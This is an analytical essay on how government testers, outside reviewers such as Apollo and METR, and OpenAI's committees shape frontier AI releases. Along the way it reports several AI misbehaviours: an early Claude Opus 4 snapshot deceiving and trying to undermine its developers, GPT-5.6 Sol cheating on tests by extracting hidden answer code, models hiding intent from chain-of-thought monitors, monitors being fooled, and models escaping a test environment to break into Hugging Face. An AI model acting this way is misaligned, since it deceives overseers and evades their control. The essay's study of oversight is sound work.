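The public evidence suggests that the jailbreak was minor. Its most serious result was code that exploited a single weakness, and Anthropic later reported that all eight of the other models it tried could reproduce that result, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, also told Axios that the government's response went far beyond what the research supported.

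The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, made a reasonable case for worrying anyway. Anthropic itself had decided that the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards, so if people could easily get around them, the public version might be too dangerous as well. This argument depends on how much of the underlying model's capability the jailbreak unlocked, and the government has not published evidence that it unlocked much.

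Officials also had reasons to act that predated Fable 5's release. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic was also in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

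The directive's scope also suggests that the government had reasons beyond the jailbreak. Amazon had broken the safeguards on Fable 5, but the directive also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to break and no public users. The jailbreak probably determined when the government acted, while the government's wider distrust of Anthropic helped determine how much the directive covered.

Government testers had worked on Fable 5 before its launch, but whatever the testers had advised, the government raised no objection until a phone call from an investor. A developer could reasonably conclude that cooperating with the testers gave it no protection against a later ban, and that would weaken one of CAISI's better arguments for cooperation.

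### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic "no longer required" a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, as quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

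Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) admits that the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company still maintained that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. Outside pressure is very probably why it made its product slightly worse to solve a problem it considered minor. This is better evidence of counterfactual influence than most of the repairs AISI can point to, but the influence came from the directive rather than from advice.

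CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards that their department had treated as a threat to national security. However, the public knows CAISI's opinion only through Anthropic, which benefited from it.

The directive may also have improved the centre's access. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work with them, and computing power for their research. It also said it would quickly report serious jailbreaks. Anthropic had already worked with the government for nearly two years, so some of this would have happened anyway, but it had a strong reason to offer more while it was trying to get its best model back on sale.

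Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools allow
- how many different harmful tasks it unlocks
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same things. It might score higher on the third, since by Anthropic's description it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Its overall score would therefore depend on how the scale weighs the criteria. An agreed scale would help CAISI and AISI argue that a finding is serious, but developers who write the scale also have some control over which findings count as serious.

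### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, news emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The two offices wanted OpenAI to start with a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' source said they made the request because GPT-5.6 had cyber skills similar to those of Mythos.

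OpenAI began a limited preview the next day. It sent the government names of possible customers, received feedback, and gave access only to customers whom officials had cleared. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, an announcement named after the largest version, OpenAI attributed the limit to the government's request. It also said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cybersecurity defenders. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees much the same.

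CAISI then tested the model further. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed through the testing to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light (*Scoop*). OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive" (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*).

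The request clearly affected who got the model first. OpenAI had no reason to invent that, since it disliked the arrangement and said so. The request probably also delayed the release, but by less than the full 13 days, because OpenAI cited its own uncertainty about the model as another reason for a phased release, and its staff planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch. Altman's "many changes" are the hardest to judge, because the phrase could cover anything from a rebuilt filter to a rewritten help page.

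### Advice, a request or a command

Advice leaves a company free to judge whether a proposal is sensible. A request asks the company to comply even if it disagrees, but the company can refuse without punishment, whereas refusing a command carries a penalty. The White House described its dealings with OpenAI as something close to advice. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios in July, adding that decisions about releases belonged entirely to the companies.

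Officials had spoken differently a month earlier. One told Axios in June that any model at Mythos' level or above would have to go through the administration. The day before the news about GPT-5.6 broke, Lutnick spoke to Altman because he wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Lutnick had signed the letter to Anthropic 12 days before that conversation, which probably put pressure on Altman even if Lutnick didn't mention it.

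OpenAI explained the limited preview as "the strongest path to broader availability", which makes sense only if refusing might have led to a longer delay. One person familiar with the Fable 5 case had predicted this effect, telling Axios that the directive had created "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not defy the White House.

There are also reasons to think OpenAI might have agreed without the directive. It had been discussing the release with officials since before the directive. Postponing a launch is much easier than withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people, and OpenAI was on better terms with the administration than Anthropic was. Anthropic turned down a similar demand on the morning of 12 June, before any company had seen such a directive, whereas OpenAI accepted one on 25 June. This contrast suggests that the directive mattered, but it is weak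 evidence because the two companies and their situations differed in many ways.

The staged release was therefore legally a request but worked at least partly as a command, so it is weak evidence that developers postpone launches because an adviser asks them to. The changes made during the delay are better evidence of persuasion, because a threat could make OpenAI wait but could not identify what needed fixing. CAISI and OpenAI's experts had to work that out together. This fits AISI's record, in which technical advice has improved safeguards but is not known to have stopped a launch.

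Informal pressure also has drawbacks that a formal veto might avoid. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, complained of an "informal" licensing system without consistent rules or limits on state power. A company that voluntarily agrees to a request has no official decision to appeal. A government can also ask more of a developer it dislikes than of that developer's rivals, and outsiders will find the unequal treatment hard to prove.

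### A finished framework that nobody published

The executive order's framework was supposed to replace these improvised arrangements. The White House announced on 3 August that it had met its deadline two days earlier, but would not reveal the framework's contents. The tests and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was unclassified, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, but the White House still kept it private. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

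The framework would cover the top American models and exempt open-weight ones, according to three people familiar with it cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Open-weight models were less capable at the time, and a government cannot usefully limit the first users of a model that anyone can download. But the exemption would leave a gap if an open-weight model caught up with the top models.

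In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the framework's secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). A coalition from the left and the right also called for its publication. Open-source developers had mostly been unable to see the framework in advance, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on growing concern about AI threats. By the end of the month the administration had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy, but it then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

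There is a good argument for keeping the tests secret. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them, or to do just badly enough to stay below the threshold. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, made a similar point to Axios about companies gaming any benchmark that regulators adopt. But publishing the procedure (who reviews a model, how long they may take and how a developer can object) would not help anyone cheat, and it would tell smaller developers what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already know.

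### What secrecy and dependence do to an adviser

Within days of the June order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. Since then the centre, now called CAISSI, has also begun reporting informally to the White House.

Now that CAISI no longer publishes its findings, it has lost one of the few sources of pressure available to an adviser without a veto. Insurers could see the committee's vote on aducanumab, but if CAISI warns a developer about a model and the developer releases it anyway, customers will not know about the warning. Outside researchers also cannot find mistakes in the centre's work, which matters because a bad test can harm a developer.

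A closer connection to the White House, by contrast, increases the centre's power, because developers have more reason to listen to testers whose findings go straight to people who can delay a launch. Officials might also hear technical advice sooner than they did in June, when Jassy reached the Treasury Secretary before anyone had established how serious the jailbreak was. Someone from CAISI in the room that Friday might have pointed out that weaker models could do the same.

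But the connection also gives the centre a second audience to please. An official who wants to punish a company may prefer a severe report, and one who wants an American model on sale before a Chinese rival may prefer a mild one. Such pressure is harder to detect when the connection is informal, because there may be no record of who asked for what. The centre's staff may resist it completely, but outsiders would have no way of knowing, so even an honest finding becomes less persuasive.

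Secrecy and political dependence harm a tester's reputation more in combination, because publishing methods and results can make up for dependence, and visible independence can make up for secrecy. CAISI has had to give up much of its ability to publish and some of its visible independence. Its influence may well have grown since June, but more of that influence now comes from the White House's power and less from the quality of the testing.

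### Proposals for a power to block

Anthropic ended its statement of 12 June by supporting a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that the process was set out in law, transparent and based on technical facts. By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for such a power, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article published that month by Transformer, a news site about AI policy. They differ in how much else they would do:

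| Proposal | Main feature apart from the power to block |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and the government may limit how fast capabilities grow |

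The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious proposal, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Models have changed so quickly that the first ones it covered might be two or three generations beyond Fable 5.

Many of the objections to such a power are ones critics raised in June. Sacks had defended the directive against Anthropic, but after the request to OpenAI he warned that restricting advanced models would endanger America's lead in AI, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. The article also cites two evaluations in which Chinese systems matched the best American ones on cybersecurity. If that is correct, blocking an American model protects the public less than it seems to, because attackers can use a Chinese one. This argument is weaker for a model clearly ahead of every alternative, which is also the kind a regulator would most want to block.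 Bloomberg reported in November that President Trump remained opposed to what he calls "robust regulation".

Investors objected to both delays and unpredictability. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation and that it is hard to build a business around "a moving target". That complaint is an argument for a law. The government has already blocked one developer's models and delayed another's without any of these bills, so Congress is partly choosing between a power with rules and the power that officials used in June. But unless a new law also limited export controls, a developer could win approval from the new regulator and still receive another letter from the Commerce Secretary.

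Anthropic's own draft bill would make it much harder for the government to block a model. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October, while Anthropic was circulating it in Congress. The government could block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress.

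The Fable 5 case shows how much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under the MONITOR Act's approach, a regulator with doubts about Amazon's jailbreak could have withheld approval until Anthropic resolved them, much as the FDA can with a drug. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have had to convince a judge that a technique which also worked on weaker models threatened an imminent catastrophe. The government would almost certainly have lost, and on the public evidence, deservedly. But the same test would also protect a model whose dangers were real but poorly understood, as dangers usually are just before a launch. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of its draft about state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

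## Outside reviewers hired or invited by AI companies

Developers also invite private organisations to examine their models. The two best known are METR, an American nonprofit, and Apollo Research, a British group that studies deception by AI models. Neither is part of a government that can order a model off the market, so a developer that follows their advice has probably been persuaded or wants to look careful. These cases are therefore a better test of whether advice alone changes decisions than the American government's requests are. But the developer decides what the reviewers see, when they see it and, in some cases, whether they may publish.

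### The terms of a review

Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4 that it had contracted Apollo to test an early version of the model. Its description of the work doesn't include the fee or how long Apollo had.

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access to models and free tokens, the units in which they charge for use. Donors help to pay for its staff, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR could therefore survive angering a developer more easily than a firm that depends on fees could, but it would lose access to that developer's unreleased models. METR lists 15 model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. It carried out 12 in partnership with developers and the other three, which covered Chinese models,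 without any company's involvement.

METR signs a nondisclosure agreement before it sees confidential material, and the developer then checks the review before publication. For two reviews in spring 2026, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR doesn't mention that developers have to reply to its criticisms, though Anthropic answered many of them.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

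Apollo tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a copy saved before training was complete, for its willingness and ability to deceive people and sabotage their work. Most of the tests began with a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, telling the model to pursue some goal "at any cost".

The snapshot deceived strategically more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. It sometimes kept up the deception under questioning, and it tried to undermine its developers in ways that would probably have failed. Apollo didn't think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe this way, but it schemed so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised Anthropic against deploying it "either internally or externally".

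Anthropic largely accepted the findings, which matched what its own staff had seen. It attributed most of the behaviour to the snapshot's tendency to obey harmful system prompts. While investigating, it found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset (examples used late in training to shape behaviour) that contained such prompts. The missing data were only part of the cause, and Anthropic had to change its training in several ways. It pointed out that Apollo's scenarios were artificial and that none used an ordinary system prompt, but it still called the increase in bad behaviour since its previous model "highly concerning".

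Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It relied on similar scenarios of its own and believed that the final model behaved roughly like other models already in use. This is supported by a related test in which a system prompt told the model to help sell sham medical products. Early snapshots complied in almost every case, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

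Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its ASL-3 standard, which brought in stronger safeguards, mainly against people misusing or stealing a model. The company responded to Apollo's concern by retraining the model.

Anthropic technically followed Apollo's advice by not releasing the snapshot, but developers don't normally release unfinished snapshots. Anthropic's staff had found the same fault themselves and would surely have wanted to fix it whatever Apollo said. Apollo may have made the problem seem more urgent, or shown that it was worse than the staff had thought. The case is reasonable evidence that outside testers can find a serious fault, but weak evidence that their advice changed a release decision.

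Anthropic's decision not to have Apollo retest the final model is harder to defend. One commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it "a strange choice" to hire Apollo, receive such a warning and not hire it again. Anthropic's own test scenarios were a fair substitute, since the company understood much of the cause of the problem. But a developer that has just retrained a model to fix a fault may write tests that resemble the new training, and the model could then pass them while still failing Apollo's.

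METR did some follow-up when it began reviewing Anthropic's risk analysis in August, three months after Claude Opus 4's public release. Anthropic allowed METR to talk to Apollo about the early snapshot. METR also asked how the company had dealt with a "deceptive AI" persona in early snapshots, and received evidence.

The same commenter thought it far worse that other companies neither admitted such risks nor took reasonable precautions. Fortune (2025) also noted recent criticism of Google and OpenAI for publishing their safety reports late or not at all. Developers can avoid bad headlines by leaving out a reviewer's harshest sentence, so the number of other reviewers who have advised delay or restriction is unknown. METR advised neither in the four reviews discussed below.

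### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's work for Anthropic was different because METR mostly reviewed the company's arguments. In a risk report, a developer explains why it believes its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR checks whether the evidence supports that conclusion and whether the developer has good reasons for what it leaves out of the public version.

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was practice for possible future obligations. It covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were both already on sale. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review and some of the data behind earlier tests. It also gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. It planned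 to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had completed only one interview when it published the review.

One of those assumptions concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Monitors can read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but if training penalises a model for writing them down, it may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on its models. After METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and rewrote parts of the report.

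This is some of the best evidence that an adviser to an AI company changed what the company would otherwise have done, because Anthropic changed its answer after METR questioned it. There is no sign that Anthropic would have reopened the matter without METR's questions. Anthropic also suggested changes for future models, which METR welcomed. But the discovery came months after the launch, so it could affect only the report and later models.

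METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, but disputed some of the reasoning. It thought Claude Opus 4 might act on bad motives or recognise a test without revealing this in its written reasoning. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new, so Anthropic had resolved at least 11 of the original 23.

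The next review concerned Claude Opus 4.6. According to its policy change log, Anthropic published its sabotage report on 10 February 2026, and METR officially began its review the next day. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and sent a draft two weeks later. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

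The largest disagreements remained after the revision. METR thought that the model might have recognised that Anthropic was testing it, which would make its good behaviour in those tests less reassuring. It listed several kinds of misbehaviour that other testing had revealed, such as cheating on software tasks. METR said it was uncertain about the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's assessment. It also recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all of its internal use of Claude Code, a programming tool, instead of 10 per cent.

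In its summary, METR (2026) still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers are right to use such evidence, but it means METR's agreement in March can't show what it would have advised before the launch, when that evidence didn't exist.

The third review, published in May, was the most critical. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research, and its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. METR pointed out that an employee who put the chance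 at 45 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

Five of the 16 participants had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question again, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and published one review of the original text and another that allowed for the correction. Publishing both was useful because readers could see what Anthropic had written before a reviewer objected.

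Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but METR (2026) would probably have rejected it on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. METR accepted it because of its own tests and because there was no public report that the model had automated a key field of research. The review did not cover the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which selected partners already had.

No release depended on any of these three reviews. They influenced what Anthropic told the public, and perhaps how it will test later models.

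### A review of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol early enough that the review could, in principle, affect a release. METR published its findings on 26 June 2026, the day the limited preview began. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a version without the usual guardrails, and access to the model's raw chain of thought.

METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model can complete half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

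| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR (2026) did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded, partly from other test scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also put the model below "High", the next threshold down, but METR's review does not establish whether that was right.

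METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported incidents of misbehaviour in its own use of the model. It said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. This worry is sensible, but it makes the findings hard to turn into advice about a launch. If frequent and rare misbehaviour can both be bad signs, a developer needs another way to decide whether to wait.

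METR also warned readers not to treat the review as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, and the company could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. According to METR, both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

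Set side by side, the five reviews had little opportunity to stop a launch:

| Review | Developer's control over publication | Model's status on publication | Advice to delay or restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, early Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic published Apollo's summary itself | Final version released the same day | Yes, for the early version |
| METR, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Confidentiality check | On sale | No |
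| METR, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | General veto, not used | On sale | No |
| METR, automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | General veto, not used | On sale | No |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Approval required | Limited preview | No |

METR has since argued for moving away from reviews of single launches, because developers use their strongest models internally before selling them and a review at launch can come too late for some risks. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the internal use of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing from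 readers that was important to its conclusions.

Periodic reviews should give METR better access and more time. But they are less closely tied to any particular release, since a developer can launch several models between reviews.

### Rules that require outside review

Until recently, a developer could decide not to invite outside reviewers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes that harder for developers that sign it. They promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models that may pose "systemic risks", the EU's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, and when the developer searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty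 when it judges the risk.

The code does not let the evaluators block a model. But signatories have to report on their models to the European AI Office, so a critical finding can reach a body that helps enforce the EU's AI Act. METR also gives the office technical assistance, which lets the group influence European oversight without a developer's invitation.

Anthropic has written external review into its own rules. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, the company must commission a full external review of a risk report when two conditions are met:

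- the report covers a model that can automate AI research, or dramatically speed it up, by the policy's definition
- the public version leaves out so much that outsiders could not meaningfully judge the conclusions

Anthropic decides whether a model meets the first condition. The second is harder for executives to avoid, because a report can also be declared significantly redacted by the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to protect the company's public mission. Since April, the trust has been able to request a review whether or not the conditions are met, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

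The reviewers receive a nearly complete report and have 30 days to comment publicly. METR needed longer than that for two of its three Anthropic reviews. Reviewers must not disclose confidential information, but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. As written, these terms clearly improve on the general veto that the company held in the spring.

Reviewers still come late in the process. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a risk report and make the final decision about deployment. The report then goes to the board and the trust, and Anthropic has another week to send it to the reviewers. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider the report, and may later require this. Anthropic also issues risk reports every three to six months but releases new models on a separate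 schedule. The rules on external review do not require Anthropic to answer the reviewers or follow their recommendations.

A critical review might have had more force under Anthropic's old policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. A reviewer who showed that the safeguards were inadequate could have held Anthropic to that promise. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with narrower commitments, including one to delay when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors. It argued, perhaps correctly, that pausing while others continued could leave the least careful developers to set the pace. The same version of the policy strengthened outside review but reduced what Anthropic could be required to do after a bad one.

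### Payment and independence

Critics of this system object that reviewers who depend on a company for money will be reluctant to offend it. Such reviewers can soften their findings without lying, by choosing a milder word, calling an issue minor, or accepting the company's promise to do more work later in place of evidence.

The record doesn't support a simple claim that payment makes reviewers more lenient. Apollo, which Anthropic hired, gave the only advice against deployment among the five reviews. METR took no fee and agreed with the developer's main conclusion every time. But five reviews are too few to show much about the effect of payment, particularly as Anthropic chose to publish Apollo's advice and outsiders cannot count the warnings that developers did not publish. The early snapshot Apollo reviewed may also have been worse than anything METR reviewed.

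Reviewers also depend on companies for access, even when they are not paid. METR could not have questioned Anthropic's account of its training if the company had refused to share it. Under Anthropic's policy, which addresses financial dependence, reviewers cannot have a stake in the company and should not depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies. A group funded by donations can meet that standard and still worry about losing access.

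A right to publish is probably the best protection. If reviewers can publish whatever the developer thinks of their findings, being too gentle can damage their reputation, and a developer that drops them after a harsh review can expect questions. METR has shown that it will use what freedom it has. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents, and METR reported that the researcher had disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. It added that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would almost immediately have caught the researcher's planning if they could have read it.

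Having several reviewers also helps, though less reliably. Apollo's findings gave METR something specific to ask about, and a reviewer who misses a serious fault may be embarrassed when a rival finds it. Because METR works with four companies at once, no single company can end that work. But if the developer chooses the reviewers, competition can reward the most agreeable reviewer instead of the most careful one. The trust's power to approve Anthropic's reviewers partly addresses this problem, and would address it better if the trust also chose them.

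## OpenAI's safety committee and its well-being council

AI companies also take advice from bodies they have set up. OpenAI has three with some say in what it releases. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members, can delay or stop a release. The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, made up of outside researchers, can only advise. Comparing bodies within one company removes the differences between developers, though the three also deal with different subjects.

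### The Safety Advisory Group

The group works under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm. The framework has two main capability thresholds, High and, above it, Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches High. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

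The group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. It can recommend a release, ask for stronger safeguards or advise a delay, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The group's members can learn of problems earlier than an outside tester would, but they work for the people they advise. Their recommendations are private, so outsiders can't calculate how often the leadership follows them.

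The framework had its hardest test in August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company slowed Astra's development, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Much of the work on Astra had to wait until OpenAI had moved it to more secure systems.

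OpenAI did not reveal what the group had recommended, but the group's job is to judge thresholds, so it very probably helped to reach the finding about Astra. After that finding, leaders who wanted to carry on as before would have had to dispute it or break the published rule.

However, OpenAI gave a second reason for slowing down. In July it had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This embarrassment might have led OpenAI to slow down even without a framework.

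The framework also does not list the safeguards that a Critical model needs. The company had meant to add them before any model reached that level, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, reported that OpenAI had still not done so by September. The group judging Astra's safeguards therefore had no agreed standard for whether they were sufficient. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and later released GPT-6 Astra.

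### How the Safety and Security Committee acquired a veto

The committee began as an advisory body and gained its present powers in two steps:

| Date | Committee's power | Members from management |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Recommend measures to the full board | The chief executive, Sam Altman, and five technical and policy leaders |
| September 2024 | Delay a release until OpenAI has dealt with safety concerns | None |
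| October 2025 | Require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds allow it | None |

OpenAI (2024) gave the new committee 90 days to review the company's safety processes. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI announced recommendations in five areas and said it was adopting them. This full acceptance is very weak evidence of influence, because the committee's original members included the chair of the board that received the recommendations and the chief executive who would have to carry them out. Several were also mild, such as looking for more ways to explain the company's safety work.

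One recommendation did make a large difference. The committee became independent of management, and Altman left it. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Fortune (2024) noted that the committee could now delay launches as well as make recommendations. This gave it a veto, but OpenAI said the committee would exercise oversight "along with the full board", which left some doubt about whether it could act alone.

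The agreements of October 2025 removed most of that doubt. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit and wanted a new corporate structure that would make it easier to raise money. It needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, because both supervise charities. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) record the company's commitments, which include the following:

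- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, which controls the new for-profit company.
- A contract gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, but may attend the company's board meetings and receives its safety information.
- When directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
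- OpenAI must tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The agreements' main value is therefore that OpenAI cannot quietly take those powers away. Before October 2025, the board that had given the committee its veto could simply have withdrawn it.

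The committee's independence is still limited. Its other three members sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. They must set aside shareholders' interests when they consider a launch, then take those interests into account at other meetings. The nonprofit also gains from the company's commercial success because it owns a stake worth close to $200 billion.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. All the committee's members are part-time, which makes it hard for them to check what the company tells them. The coalition opposed the restructuring and may be inclined to see failures. If this finding is wrong, though, OpenAI could easily correct it by publishing how many people work for the committee.

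### Two known delays

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. He answered publicly six months later, when he testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of the company's founders. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of models. It had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter said that the company had not resisted.

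Kolter had an interest in showing that the committee worked, since OpenAI was defending itself in court. His basic claim is still probably true, because the company's own records could disprove it if he had invented the two delays. He did not name the models, but GPT-5.6 cannot be one of them, because OpenAI staged that release at the government's request a month after he testified.

The delays that began with questions may matter more than the two formal requests. A model can't launch until the committee completes its final review, so a request for more data can delay the launch even if no member wants to stop it. Drug advisory committees can cause similar delays by raising doubts, but a developer can launch before answering a question from AISI.

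The lack of resistance is harder to interpret. The company may respect the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for short delays that the engineers wanted anyway. In the second case, its record, like that of Australia's intelligence committee, would mostly reflect prior agreement. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need to know how many models the committee has reviewed, how long the delays lasted and what OpenAI changed during them.

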